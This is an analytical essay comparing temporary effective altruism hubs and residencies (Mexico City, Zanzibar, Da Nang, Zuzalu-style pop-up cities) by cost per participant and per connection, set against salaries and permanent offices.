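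The most serious complaint was that most people in the programme were not Mexican and many of them, including the participant, had little to do with Mexican members. The participant accepted part of the blame for not seeking them out but thought the organisers should have done more to bring the two groups together. When the participant applied, the organisers had presented the programme as a way to help the community in Mexico and launch a hub there.

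Malagón answered that she had designed the fellowship to strengthen ties between Latin America and the rest of the movement, that it had never been only about Mexico, and that this was clear from the application. She said it had led to valuable connections, especially for people from poorer countries who could not easily have made them elsewhere. She agreed that the team could have communicated better but thought participants also had a responsibility to read what it had written.

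The organisers' 2022 writing gives both of them some support. In the announcement, Malagón named contact between Latin Americans and the international community as a goal. But she began by asking people to come and help support the existing community, and she called the city a top contender for a new hub. In September, in *Save the date EAGx LatAm*, she and her fellow organisers gave "kickstarting an EA Hub in the city" as the aim of the programme. Five weeks into the programme, Sevilla described Mexico City as a budding hub. An applicant who read this could reasonably have expected to spend a good deal of time with Mexicans. The organisers seem to have recognised the confusion, because they put clearer goals first in their list of improvements.

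The dispute is hard to settle from the survey because it concerns the people the participants came to help, and the organisers surveyed only the participants. Nobody asked the Mexican members whether they had met the visitors or whether the meetings had changed their plans. A short questionnaire for the local group, given before November and again in the spring, would have been more useful to funders than the recommendation score. Malagón eventually took a view of the expensive district similar to the participant's. In a later dispute over another office, in the fashionable Condesa district, she argued that local people did not feel welcome there and that the city had plenty of other places to work.

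### Zanzibar

In June 2022, Pieters, Formanek and Ghoor (2022) proposed a similar plan in *Cape Town Summer EA Office*. They would rent an office for about 25 people over the northern winter, giving priority to people from poorer countries without a hub and people from cold, dark places. They dropped the idea partly because the Mexico City fellowship was recruiting much the same people at the same time, and had a more established regional community and a strong team. Pieters had also seen at other residencies how many staff such a programme needs.

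A reader who lived in Cape Town had commented that the proposal's two aims, giving visitors an enjoyable place to work and building a movement for Africans, were both good but suited different cities. The reader had helped to launch a pan-African start-up incubator in Cape Town, and its team later concluded that the location had been good for their own lives but worse for their mission. Lagos, Nairobi or even Johannesburg would have served the African aim better. Pieters replied that one city could serve both aims. The reader was probably right that this is difficult, and the residency in Zanzibar soon had the same problem.

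In their announcement, the Zanzibar organisers offered up to 20 people ten weeks on the island, from 15 January to the end of March 2023, with a room, a desk, Swahili classes, a living stipend and help with travel for those who needed it. The residency was for people working on projects to improve lives in Africa, and the organisers especially encouraged those with family roots there. They brought together people who were scattered across the continent or working on it from abroad, rather than bringing experienced foreigners to a local group. Zanzibar had no group when the residency began. The choice of island had more to do with Daniel Yu, the residency's funder, whose company had opened an office there under a government scheme to attract technology firms.

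The announcement did not make clear who was in charge, and several applicants asked. Anne Nganga, who ran the residency from day to day, corrected her answers more than once. She finally said that she and other members of the Nairobi group organised it with Yu's support, in consultation with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences. An applicant who had heard nothing by the promised date asked whether the offer was genuine. A new programme in a region with few institutions needs to be ready for that question, which established programmes rarely face.

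Nganga described the routine in a newsletter interview near the end of the stay. Residents worked remotely in the morning, had lunch together, and then usually spent three hours on an organised activity, such as a guest speaker, a hangout or a small conference among themselves. On free afternoons they went to the pool, the beach bar or Stone Town, the island's old city. Their days were much more structured than those in Mexico City, where about a third of participants had been less than satisfied with the activities. Nganga thought Fumba, the new town where the residents lived, was the perfect compromise between modest costs and what they needed, including good internet and health care. She said she had made friends for life. By then she was planning a group for Zanzibar and had set up a call about a pan-African one.

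One resident disagreed with this picture, writing under the interview that Fumba was arguably what the residents had most disliked. The resident acknowledged sound reasons for choosing it, but said the rosy account left out the problems and what people had learned from them. The resident also objected to judging how the movement was doing in a whole continent by a fellowship of about 15 people, and considered the groups that had grown up in cities such as Abuja and Nairobi a better guide. The resident and several others thought community building in Africa was neglected even though money went a long way there.

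This criticism comes from the same person who wrote the long objection to the Mexico City review. The participant had attended both programmes and could compare them, but the two accounts do not corroborate each other. Most of the praise comes from organisers or people close to them. Mexico City at least has a survey, but Nganga gave no such figures in the interview, and it is not known how many of the other residents would have agreed with her or with her critic.

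In 2026 another organisation, Zanzalu, invited applications for a shorter residency on the island. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed this Vanguard Residency for 25 July to 8 August. It was fully funded and open to early-career Africans and to others whose work focused on Africa. It offered office hours and small-group sessions with mentors from fields such as economic development, investing and governance. This plan relied less on chance than the one in Mexico City, because meetings between newcomers and experienced people were part of the programme.

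## The case for spending the money on staff, offices and visits to existing hubs

The participant who complained of meeting few Mexicans in Mexico City also calculated that the programme's cost, about $330,000, would have paid eight full-time organisers in Latin America for a year at $40,000 each. The participant thought funders should ask of every residency whether it would do more for a community than the organisers they could hire instead.

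Sceptics of temporary hubs mostly argue that the money would have done more if spent on local salaries, rent for a permanent office or plane tickets to Berkeley, even if visitors enjoyed themselves and met useful people. The Mexico City organisers published their budget, so readers can check the claim against the figures for that fellowship.

### What the Mexico City money bought

The organisers' review breaks the total of $332,596 into five items. The last column below divides the cost of flights among all 102 participants, and the cost of the other items among the 35 places Malagón had planned to fill for thirteen weeks.

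| Item | Cost | Cost per place or participant |
|---|---|---|
| Shared house | $118,100 | $1,125 a month per place |
| Food | $88,000 | $193 a week per place |
| Flights | $58,900 | $577 per participant |
| Office | $41,900 | $399 a month per place |
| Activities and other expenses | $25,696 | $56 a week per place |
| Total | $332,596 | $3,261 per participant |

The organisers put the cost of hosting one person for a week at $602, excluding flights because fares varied. The total without flights is $273,696, which at that rate covers about 455 person-weeks, or an average of 35 people over thirteen weeks, as planned. But they also reported an average stay of around four weeks, which implies only about 400 person-weeks, or about 31 people. Either the average stay was closer to four and a half weeks, or the organisers divided the cost by the places they had rented, including any left empty,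 in which case each week that someone actually stayed cost about $670.

Even a group of 35 only just meets the standard in *Some intuitions about fellowship programs*, whose writer has more experience of such programmes than most. The post recommends over 30 participants who regularly run into each other, along with active programming, basic food and medical care, and dates that everyone knows. The writer feels, without giving an argument, that a residency needs all of these to be worth its cost. If so, an organiser cannot save money by inviting half as many people, and has to spend less per person instead.

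Mexico City had room for such savings. The office was cheap, at about $400 a month per desk, compared with 880 euros at Fixed Point. The house was less of a bargain, at $1,125 a month per place, compared with $1,600 to $1,800 for a single room near the Berkeley offices. Food came to about $19 for each weekday breakfast or lunch, if only the people in the 35 places ate there. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers, was asking £8.50 a meal ($11 to $12) in 2025. So part of the sceptics' complaint is about the choice of an expensive district and caterer.

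The budget has no line for the organisers' own pay, which helps the sceptics. Malagón mentioned paying contractors, but the breakdown does not show whether the total includes that money. Two people working for half a year at the participant's rate of $40,000 a year would add another $40,000.

### Eight organisers for a year

Malagón thought the comparison with salaries was unfair. She replied that when the team received its grant, there was money for both a residency and full-time jobs, and that several people in the movement already had grants. She added that the team had published the cost so that people could compare similar programmes with it.

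This is a reasonable defence of the decision in 2022. A Future Fund grant-maker who turned the Mexico City team down would probably have backed some other unusual project rather than eight salaries. But money stopped being plentiful ten days after the programme began. A funder considering a residency today has to choose between it and other uses of the money, and the participant's sum is the right place to start.

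The case for hiring organisers is strongest if the aim is outreach. Eight full-time people work about 14,000 hours a year, while Malagón's plan asked its twenty fellows for 480 at most. By Sevilla's admittedly partial count, she and Laura González had brought about ten people to high engagement through their camps in roughly a year and a half. At the same rate per person, eight organisers would bring nearly thirty people to that level in a year.

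The organisers might well have fallen short of it. Their salaries would not have paid for any camps, and later recruits tend to be less keen than the first. Eight suitable people would also have been hard to find in a region where hardly anyone had been paid to do the work before 2021. Organisers who started that November would have faced the same halt in public outreach that emptied the fellowship's calendar.

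A local organiser also can't supply the visitors' first-hand knowledge of their fields, but a funder could pay for both organisers and visits. Seven salaries of $40,000 would have left about $52,600, enough for almost 30 two-week visits by specialists at the fellowship's prices. The specialists would have come one or two at a time and gained little from one another. That would have been a small loss for a programme meant to help Latin Americans, and the organisers could have chosen each visitor to suit the people they would meet.

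The comparison with salaries matters less when the funder would not have paid for salaries anyway. Daniel Yu funded the Zanzibar residency privately, and no public statement by Yu or Nganga suggests that the money would otherwise have gone to organisers.

An office is the other obvious use of the money. The whole grant would have paid the rent on the organisers' Mexico City office for almost two years, and local members could have used it after the visitors left, if there were enough of them to fill it. A busy office in an existing hub looks like an even better use of the money. Mox, a four-floor shared workspace in San Francisco for AI safety and effective altruism, has 183 members, and 50 to 80 people work there on a typical day. In early 2026 it cost about $130,000 a month to run and took in about $100,000. A grant the size of Mexico City's would have covered the shortfall for eleven months.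 But such a grant would make that much difference only if the office could not find the money elsewhere, and Mox reached its $450,000 fundraising goal on 16 March.

### The price of a connection

The fellowship's organisers judged its cost by the number of new professional connections. The body of their review gives $466 per connection, which is $332,596 divided by the 714 connections they estimated from their survey. The quick facts at the top give $371. This lower figure probably leaves out the office and the activities, because the house, food and flights add up to $265,000, or $371 per connection. A funder should use the higher figure.

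The January conference in the same city cost $225 per connection, which Ikta and colleagues calculated from spending of $242,732, excluding their own wages. The fellowship's connections therefore look about twice as expensive. If the conference's organisers halved their count of connections and the fellowship's organisers did not, the comparable conference figure is $112, and the fellowship cost four times as much per connection.

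The word "connection" may also have meant different things to the two sets of respondents. After a weekend of half-hour meetings, a person "you feel comfortable reaching out to" could be anyone likely to answer an email. People who have shared a house for a month may use a stricter standard and leave out housemates they only greeted, or they may list everyone who lived there. The fellowship's organisers did not publish the question they asked, but they saw a reason to accept the higher price in the fact that most connections were close and might help people's careers.

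The team behind the next conference, in February 2024, tried to measure closeness. The *EAGxLATAM 2024 retrospective* reports that attendees described 42% of their new connections as meaningful, which the team intended to mean mutual respect and care, with promising long-term potential. The conference cost $83 per connection, again excluding wages, or about $197 per meaningful connection. Even if all 714 of the fellowship's connections were meaningful, each cost more than twice that. However, the 2024 team had cut spending by 48% in a year, and a second fellowship might have found similar savings.

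Conferences have stayed cheap since. *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* (Herbert, 2026) reported a cost of 387 euros per attendee and ten new connections each. Because two attendees share each connection, that is about 77 euros per connection.

The fullest comparison of small gatherings with large ones covers retreats, which last days rather than months. *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* (Base, 2023) compares five regional conferences with seven retreats that the Centre for Effective Altruism supported in the second half of 2022. The conferences cost about $880 per participant and the retreats $1,573. Participants made an average of 7.1 connections at the conferences and 6.8 at the retreats, and thought that 3.0 and 2.9 of these, respectively, might advance their work. After allowing for events that would have gone ahead without the Centre's support, Base put the cost per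 connection at $152 for conferences and $310 for retreats. Base had previously argued that retreats foster deeper connections, but found no evidence of this in the participant surveys. The gap in cost-effectiveness narrowed when Base scored outcomes such as new jobs and projects, and almost closed when the highest scores were capped, as a reader had suggested.

Some readers who had been to both conferences and retreats rejected a head count as the measure. One had attended about five conferences and, six months after each, would have asked almost nobody from it for a favour, but still considered nearly everyone from a retreat a decade earlier a friend. This reader wanted to measure how large a favour people would do for each other, and for how many years. That measure would suit a residency better than a head count, though nobody has collected such figures for a residency.

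Base's data also show how misleading cost per connection can be. An online conference cost $50 to $80 per person and produced about half as many connections per person as an in-person one, so anyone who followed the measure strictly would stop holding events in person. The measure also leaves out participants' time. A conference takes up a weekend plus travel, whereas most visitors to Mexico City kept doing their jobs. The fellowship looks better on cost per day spent together. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) put the cost of its main conferences in 2022 and 2023 at $1,500 to $2,500 per person per event, while the fellowship spent $3,261 per person on about four weeks.

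### Connections that would have formed anyway

A connection is worth paying for only if it would not have formed without the programme. The table shows the cost of each such additional connection, assuming a given share of the fellowship's 714 connections would have formed anyway. The last column gives the share of the conference's connections that would also have had to form anyway for the conference and the fellowship to cost the same per additional connection.

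| Share of the fellowship's connections that would have formed anyway | Cost of each remaining connection | Matching share for the conference |
|---|---|---|
| none | $466 | 52% |
| 25% | $621 | 64% |
| 50% | $932 | 76% |
| 75% | $1,863 | 88% |

So the fellowship does better than the conference only if the conference's connections were much more likely than the fellowship's to have formed anyway. That is hard to believe, because the conference drew many Latin Americans who seldom attended other conferences, while the fellowship's experienced visitors from the United States and Europe already meet each other at conferences and in shared offices. Some of the fellowship's connections may have formed at the January conference, which fellows attended, and both teams may have counted them.

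In her reply to her critic, Malagón emphasized people from poorer countries, which suggests a fairer way to count connections. Suppose about a third of the 102 participants were Latin American, connections formed at random, and only those involving at least one Latin American count. About 54% would qualify, at roughly $855 each. The real cost could be lower or higher, depending on whether visitors sought out newcomers or kept to people like themselves. By the participant's account, many of them kept to themselves.

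### Whether hubs take people from one another

Hubs compete for people as well as money. A reader of the 2022 Prague announcement compared them to American states that outbid each other to lure companies. If every funded hub draws its people from other funded hubs, donors pay for a lot of travel without making the field more concentrated. The reader doubted that things were this bad in practice, guessing that smaller hubs mostly attract people who live nearby or have no hub. The reader also suggested that residencies give priority to people without one.

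The reply from Prague, that the season would only make an existing community better known, is a good answer to anyone who thinks Epistea was founding a hub from nothing. It does not address the competition between hubs for residents, since Epistea offered stipends, travel and housing to people who could have spent the autumn elsewhere. A better defence is that residents go home after ten weeks, whereas a permanent hub that recruits someone from Berlin takes them away for years.

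The share of residents who came from cities that already had a hub would show how much borrowing went on. The Mexico City review gives the number of countries represented, 25, but not the number of people who came from Berkeley, London or Oxford. The programmes appear to have shared a fairly small pool of people, since the critic of the Mexico City fellowship also went to Zanzibar and the Dubai organiser drew advisers from three earlier programmes.

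Competition helped to stop one programme. Pieters and colleagues saw their planned office in Cape Town as a cheap six-month trial, and wanted very strong reasons before spending heavily on anything permanent. If it went well, they imagined an office for 75 to 100 people by 2035, with twice as many each northern winter, when Americans and Europeans would come to escape the dark. They intended the office to work alongside full-time organisers in Africa, so they did not see the two as rivals for the same grant. The reader who thought Cape Town a poor base for an African movement said that its start-ups tended to expand to Britain or the United States, while the companies that had spread across Africa had mostly started in Nigeria.

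Jordan Pieters dropped the plan partly to avoid competing with Mexico City for the same participants. If they were the same people, the movement lost little. But Mexico City was a poor substitute for the Africans whom the plan gave priority, and Yu soon used private money to fund a residency closer to home for some of them. In July 2023 Pieters said the idea was still on hold because the FTX collapse had changed the funding, and because Pieters did not know how useful or cost-effective the residencies in Prague, Mexico City and Zanzibar had been and wanted more data on them before running another. The Mexico City budget provides some of that data, but it shows only the cost of what the organisers provided, and Pieters also needed to know the results.

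### A few weeks where the field already is

Someone with a month to spare can also spend it in a permanent hub. The Mexico City fellowship had 31 to 35 visitors at a time, while visiting fellows at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, join more than 100 AI safety researchers. Because those researchers are there all year, visitors do not need to agree on dates.

Several of these places take short-term visitors. FAR.AI's *Programs* describes FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley that hosts people free for up to four weeks. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* lasts longer and covers housing, travel and weekday meals. LISA's *Membership overview* lists a visiting membership for people who mainly work elsewhere, and Mox gives the staff of partner organisations free access.

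| Place | Who can come | Length of stay | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI (FAR.Labs), Berkeley | people working on trustworthy and secure AI | up to four weeks | free; longer memberships at prices that cover costs |
| Constellation, Berkeley | people working full-time on AI safety or close to it | three to six months | housing, travel and meals, but no stipend |
| LISA, London | AI safety researchers based elsewhere | occasional | £30 a day, £120 a week or £450 a month for a desk (2025 prices) |
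| Mox, San Francisco | staff of partner organisations; other AI safety visitors can write | twice a month | free |

Constellation also hosts shorter visits by "select individuals and teams", and its *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight* mentions fees for these. According to *Visiting Researcher*, Meridian in Cambridge asks visitors to stay at least three months.

For an AI safety researcher, visiting an existing hub is hard to beat. A month's room in Berkeley at 2022 prices and a $1,000 flight come to less than $3,000, and FAR.Labs provides a free desk. The Mexico City fellowship spent $3,261 per participant on a stay of about the same length, with a third as many people in the building as at Constellation. This comparison slightly understates the cost of Berkeley, since FAR.AI still has to pay for the desk. The Constellation fellowship is also a temporary residency. It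 offers much the same housing, travel, meals and office space as Mexico City did, and fellows can use at most six months of it in any two years. Its organisers can bring fellows into an existing community instead of having to gather one first.

Someone planning a visit in the autumn of 2022 had fewer offices to ask than they would today. LISA opened in September 2023, according to *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, and Mox opened in early 2025. The best-known offices in Berkeley had unclear rules about whom they let in. Sceptics who say that visitors should simply have gone to the Bay Area are partly judging 2022 by the options available today.

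Most of these places are of no use to the people Malagón and Nganga wanted to help. A Colombian who has just finished an introductory course is not working full-time on AI safety, and would also need a visa. Mox plans to bring in foreign specialists on J-1 visas, which the United States grants for exchange programmes, but its fellowship is for established researchers and builders. Mox also supports animal welfare groups, whereas FAR.Labs, Constellation and LISA want people who work on AI. Mox has invited visitors from out of town to get in touch, especially those from Washington, London and "other hubs".

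## The case for low-cost gatherings that participants pay for

The sceptics' objection is much weaker when there is no funder. Many people in effective altruism and AI safety work remotely and pay rent somewhere anyway. If fifteen of them take rooms in the same cheap city for the same two months, they get company and a shared office for roughly what it costs to live there. In Prague in 2023, Epistea asked participants to help pay for the house. The friends who started the Da Nang hub in February 2026 did without a grant.

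The original page for the Da Nang Impact Hub listed rooms in a shared house and private rooms attached to a coworking space, about fifteen minutes' walk apart. People could also find their own place nearby. Nobody had to follow a schedule, but the organisers expected most people to work full-time on weekdays and spend their evenings together, and hoped for lasting friendships and collaborations. They also argued that a cheap city gives people more time to finish what they have started. Someone with $15,000 in savings who spends $3,000 a month has five months to start a charity or change careers, but at $1,200 a month they have just over a year.

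Those figures are only an illustration, but one participant's experience in Da Nang supports the general point. *Why more EAs should move to Vietnam* reports that housing and food together cost the participant less there than housing alone had in previous home cities. Fifteen people from the hub once took only a few hours to organise a weekend away, with a van, a driver and somewhere to sleep, for under $25 each.

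The saving depends on how long people stay and whether they still pay rent at home. If living in Da Nang saves someone $500 a month and the return flight costs $1,000, they break even after two months, provided they have given up or sublet their room at home. A self-funded hub is therefore cheapest for people who already move around, and fairly expensive for someone with a lease who can only get away for two weeks.

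### Who came to Da Nang and how it went

The organisers wrote in May 2026, in *Where should the next EA Impact Hub be*, that about half of the group worked directly for effective altruist organisations. The rest had their own projects, were learning new skills or were looking for jobs. Participants came from more than ten countries, according to the notice for a local meetup, *Da Nang Vietnam ACX Spring Schelling 2026*. Their fields included AI safety, animal welfare and mental health. The organisers wanted applicants to know the movement's ideas but treated the application mostly as a formality.

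EA Impact Hubs reported that the pilot had gone very well, and that people especially liked the low cost, the shared housing and how quickly they made friends. In the participant's account, seeing the same people at dinner, on calls and when their code failed was a better way to judge them than half-hour meetings at conferences, which the participant had always struggled with. The participant thought that after three weeks you know whether you want to work with someone. Advice also came faster, because a person across the table could look at a problem within two minutes, while a colleague in another time zone first needed a written explanation.

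The post was also recruiting for a spare room in April, so its enthusiasm is to be expected. In response to the common criticism that such houses become echo chambers, the writer said that the people they met in Da Nang came from unfamiliar cause areas and disagreed about what mattered, but shared a habit of taking evidence seriously. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects everyone in these houses to agree. But the organisers had admitted people who already knew effective altruism well, and someone who rejects the movement's whole approach would have challenged them in ways that an animal welfare researcher arguing with an AI safety researcher does not.

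Twenty-five people took part, many for only part of the time, and one reader estimated that well over a dozen were there in spring. One experienced writer recommended thirty or more people for fellowships, but a hub without a grant has less spending to justify and can probably manage with fewer.

### How volunteers chose the next cities

The organisers asked people where they would go next, and offered an online tool that ranked cities by cost, climate, visa rules and other factors. They received 27 responses. The wider community leaned towards Southeast Asia, while people who had lived at the Da Nang hub preferred Europe. The organisers put Sofia and Porto first, two of the Da Nang group's favourite European cities, followed by Chiang Mai, which won the overall vote.

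That order makes sense, since people who have already come once are more likely to turn up again than people who have only filled in a form. Many of the organisers also wanted somewhere to settle for a year or more, and chose the European cities partly to try them out. A funder might have asked them to pick a city where a young local group needed help, as Malagón's team did in Mexico, but volunteers who pay their own rent can choose a city where they would like to live.

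The poll closed on 27 May, less than seven weeks before the Sofia hub was due to open on 13 July. One interested reader had asked when the decision would come, because their plans for the next few months were filling up. The organisers let people come for any part of a hub and set no application deadline, so that nobody would miss out by hearing about it too late. This suits remote workers with flexible jobs, but it also weakens the incentive to attend that Epistea wanted fixed dates to create.

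Two other gatherings in 2026 used parts of the same approach. At the *EA Community Summer Camp 2026*, participants took shifts cooking and cleaning, which replaced some of the staff a conference would hire. Its organisers warned that it was not a good place to get work done. Hostačov's *Residency · Convening · Festival* offered a residential coworking week, a weekend meeting and a contemplative festival between 27 July and 13 August, for people working in fields such as AI, governance and philanthropy. It is unclear how much of the programme guests paid for.

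### Zuzalu and the pop-up cities

Technology communities had already tried living together on a larger scale. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the Ethereum blockchain, brought about 200 people to a resort in Montenegro for two months from 25 March 2023. He called the experiment Zuzalu, and he and others called this kind of gathering a pop-up city. Buterin (2023) wrote in *Why I Built Zuzalu* that he wanted something between the houses where programmers live together, which can last for years but usually hold ten or twenty people, and conferences, which hold thousands but last a week.

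Buterin thought the length of the stay mattered most. He argued that people treat a four-day conference as a break from their lives, while a two-month stay becomes their life. *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025) adds that nobody can keep up a conference's pace for two months, so people slow down and get to know each other. He also argued that 200 people were enough for smaller circles to form around Ethereum research, longevity, cooking or morning runs, and that moving between them kept the place interesting. But he sometimes found the socialising too much, and he now recommends about a quarter of the activity of a college, with agreed hours without events.

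Four people started the work in January, and about eight were doing it by February. They kept the price down by renting a hundred apartments at once in a resort that is usually empty at that time of year. A few friends looking for rooms in Da Nang could hardly have negotiated a deal of that size. The organizers also arranged a healthy breakfast for $15 per person per day and let residents book a meeting room online for their own events.

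Some people from AI safety probably took part in Zuzalu. Buterin's team circulated the application form among European rationalists, whose community overlaps heavily with AI safety, and he later named AI as one of the fields represented. *Zuzalu One Year Later*, by the cryptocurrency media company Bankless, also lists AI among the subjects of conversation. But none of these accounts gives the number of AI safety researchers, and Buterin acknowledged that the Ethereum community was by far the largest group. Zuzalu is better evidence about how long and how large a gathering should be than about what AI safety researchers get from one.

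Its participants did not pay the full price either. Subsidies allowed many people without much money to come, though Buterin admitted that they were still an elite in their social connections. About a third of participants were already digital nomads, and the few families with children stayed only a few days.

Zuzalu's successors had to find other ways to pay for themselves. More than twenty similar gatherings started within eighteen months, according to Gitcoin's *Zuzalu and Pop-Up Cities* (2026). Gitcoin funds projects in the same cryptocurrency world, so it has some interest in the movement's success. It described Edge City, the best-known organiser, as self-sustaining. Buterin had heard that Edge City was taking in more cash than it spent, but he also wrote that it was "not cheap to attend".

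So an organiser can run such gatherings without a large donor, but they can still be expensive. Short-term rentals cost more than long leases, and a team new to a place easily gets a bad deal. Edge City covers its costs by operating as a business. The friends in Da Nang avoided staff costs by doing the work themselves, which limited how much they could organise and for how many people.

Buterin found pop-ups most sustainable when several groups held them in the same place at around the same time. In Chiang Mai, five to ten groups did this, each bringing between 30 and 300 people. Each group had to recruit only its own members, but participants could also meet people from the other groups. The Chiang Mai pop-ups came closer than anything in Prague to Epistea's original idea of a season, because independent organisers chose the same place and weeks.

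### Letting residents run the programme

In Prague, staff found it exhausting to keep arranging good conversation. Volunteers with jobs cannot do that for long. Danwen Ji of Tongji University and Botao Hu of Oxford worked on software intended to hand much of the task to residents, which they describe in *Infrastructuring Pop-Up Cities with "Social Layer"* (2025). Anyone can create an event without asking permission by entering a title, time and place, and it appears on a shared calendar and map. Others can say they are coming, and the software detects when two events need the same room. Organisers can decide who may host and how newcomers prove that they belong, and can export the records for the next gathering.

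At ShanHaiWoo, a four-week gathering in north-east China, one resident used the software to announce an event called "Counting Rice". Within minutes eight people had joined and were arranging grains into patterns. One of them called it useless but fun. Ji and Hu chose this example partly because no conference committee would have accepted the session. It shows how easily residents could start an event, but it is poor evidence that such events produced anything useful.

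Ji and Hu counted 1,586 events at five gatherings and classed 1,106 of them, or 69.7%, as organised by participants rather than the official team. The last column below gives recorded attendances per event. Actual attendance was higher because many people turned up without registering.

| Gathering | Days | Participants | Events | Organised by participants | Recorded attendance per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
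| ShanHaiWoo, China, 2023 | 27 | 102 | 133 | 95% | 6.9 |
| muChiangmai, Thailand, 2023 | 47 | 120 | 118 | 39% | 4.8 |
| Edge Esmeralda, California, 2024 | 28 | 582 | 554 | 73% | 8.9 |
| Aleph, Buenos Aires, 2024 | 28 | 889 | 417 | 41% | 10.8 |
| Gathering of Tribe, Lisbon, 2024 | 6 | 151 | 364 | 98% | 3.0 |

The overall percentage falls to 61% without Lisbon, where 151 people put on about sixty events a day. These events had three recorded attendances each, so many may have been little more than logged conversations. Ji and Hu define a pop-up city as 100 to 200 people living together for four to eight weeks. Only ShanHaiWoo and muChiangmai come close to fitting that definition, since Aleph and Edge Esmeralda were far larger and Lisbon lasted less than a week.

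ShanHaiWoo is the most encouraging of the five for a group the size of Da Nang's. It had 40 hosts for 102 participants, compared with 86 for 889 at Aleph, so it seems that a small gathering can get a larger share of its members to organise something. Twenty-five friends don't need special software, and the Da Nang volunteers already organised activities for one another.

Residents can also organise too many events. One ShanHaiWoo participant recalled that spontaneous events filled every hour until everyone was exhausted. At Edge Esmeralda, some people felt overwhelmed by the hundreds of events, and the organisers introduced a daily meeting to highlight a few. A remote worker with a full-time job would be overwhelmed sooner than somebody on holiday.

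Ji and Hu helped design the software and took part in several of the gatherings, which gave them good access but meant they were not fully neutral. They did no systematic interviews afterwards because they wanted to spare participants more questions. They left later work to find out whether collaborations were still going months later.

The Pop-Up City Research Initiative set out to collect some of the missing evidence. Its founders announced in Zuletter, a newsletter for the Zuzalu community, that they had completed 71 interviews across 48 pop-up cities and organisations and were opening surveys. They planned to ask local people and sponsors as well as participants, and to publish a report at the end of April 2026 on how such gatherings differ and fail, drawing on finances and outputs as well as opinions. The announcement contains no results. With an average of about one and a half interviews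 per case, the founders had probably heard from only one person about many of the gatherings, so they would have to rely on the surveys and accounts for the rest.

Buterin noticed that pop-ups became shorter, narrower and more generic over time, until they were close to ordinary conferences and shared workshops for programmers. An organiser who relies on paying guests has a reason to shorten the stay, because far more people can spare a week than two months. The Da Nang organisers have avoided this so far. Their first hub ran well past its planned two months, and they scheduled at least six weeks for each of the next three.

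### Who can pay, and what it proves

People in Da Nang, unlike those in Mexico City, spent their own money, and some stayed on after April. This is better evidence that they valued the hub than a survey score, but they could also have stayed for the beach, or to save money if living there cost them less than living at home. The participant who wrote about the hub mentioned enjoying the warm weather. Buying a ticket to Edge City is stronger evidence, but only about people who can afford one.

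Donors had an indirect stake in the Da Nang hub even though they did not fund it, because about half of the participants worked for effective altruist organisations, and donors pay many of those salaries. This weakens the argument that a hub without donor funding needs little evidence that it works. If twelve such employees stayed two months each, they would do 24 months of paid work there. If living together made them 5% more or less productive, the movement would gain or lose more than a month of work. Employers therefore also have reason to care whether the hub helped people work, but nobody measured this.

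Requiring participants to pay their own way also limits who can come. They need savings or some income, though not necessarily a remote job, since some people in Da Nang were looking for work. A laboratory scientist or a student in Bogotá with no money for the flight would usually have to stay at home. Part of Mexico City's $602 per person-week went towards supporting people like that student, and Zuzalu also used subsidies for this. A volunteer-run hub could offer similar help without the rest of Mexico City's budget. Ten flights at Mexico City's average of $577 would cost less than $6,000, although some guests would also need help with rent.

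Volunteers have little reason to measure results, because they owe nobody a report. The Da Nang organisers published what people liked, but not how many had liked it or what they had disliked. Asking 25 people a few questions would have taken an evening, but the organisers had jobs and other plans. By April they had handed the hub to EA Vietnam, the national group, and this kind of arrangement lasts only as long as somebody is willing to take over.

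Buterin now urges communities inspired by Zuzalu to set up permanent sites, though he fears that these will turn into "glorified coworkingspaces". The Da Nang organisers may also start a longer-term hub in 2027 in one of the cities they try, if enough of them like it there.

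## How much of a permanent hub's benefit a few weeks can give

Organisers have mostly guessed how long a temporary hub should last. Buterin settled on two months, the Da Nang group on at least six weeks, and Epistea on up to three months. Nobody seems to have measured what a person gains from ten weeks among colleagues against what they would gain by moving to a permanent hub. Some economists have studied scientists who met for an evening or a week, and others have studied inventors who worked in large clusters for years.

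Visitors benefit from sharing only while they are there, and even then they miss much of what people in a large hub share, including specialists who need a steady flow of clients, such as an accountant who knows the tax rules for foreign grants or a lawyer who has handled visas for fifty researchers. A ten-week programme will not attract such people to a city, so its organisers can hire whoever already works there or learn the job themselves, as Epistea's team had to with invoices and reimbursements.

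A short stay does much less to match people with jobs than with collaborators. Suppose employers in a hub fill 24 posts a year that would suit a particular person. A resident is there for all 24, while a visitor on a ten-week stay is there for four or five. Visitors can apply for the others from home, but they will not hear about them in casual conversation at the hub. Residents, unlike visitors, can also join a risky new organisation knowing that if it fails, they can probably find another job without moving house.

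Finding a collaborator takes less time, since two people can agree on a project in an afternoon and then work on it from different countries. Some learning is quick too. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) cites a French epigeneticist who recalled hearing about microRNAs in a train station on the way to a conference, well before anyone had published on them. People can also learn in one conversation which projects have failed and who is looking for help. But a junior researcher needs months or years of working beside a senior one to pick up their judgement.

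A temporary hub is most useful to people who need a collaborator or want to know what is going on in the field. How useful it is to them depends partly on how many people are there at once.

### Possible pairs and actual overlap

Malagón planned to host 35 people at a time, enough for 595 possible pairs. Fixed Point held at most about 60 people at once in 2022, enough for 1,770. The larger group has 71% more people but almost three times as many possible pairs. This arithmetic is behind Epistea's wish to have everyone come in the same months.

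The arithmetic applies only to people who are there at the same time. The table compares three ways of keeping a house with 35 places full for twelve weeks.

| Use of the 35 places | People in total | Possible pairs among them | Pairs who overlap | Pairs together for all twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays twelve weeks | 35 | 595 | 595 | 595 |
| 20 stay; 15 places change hands every three weeks | 80 | 3,160 | 1,810 | 190 |
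| All places change hands every three weeks | 140 | 9,730 | 2,380 | 0 |

The middle row is close to the plan for Mexico City. It has 80 participants in total, but 43% of the possible pairs among them would never have been in the house together. With complete turnover, that share would have been three-quarters. The actual programme had only 11 fellows, so at most 55 pairs could have spent the whole three months together, compared with 190 under the plan. If the 91 visitors had each stayed for three weeks on random dates, about half of the pairs among them would never have met, though the January conference probably lowered that share.

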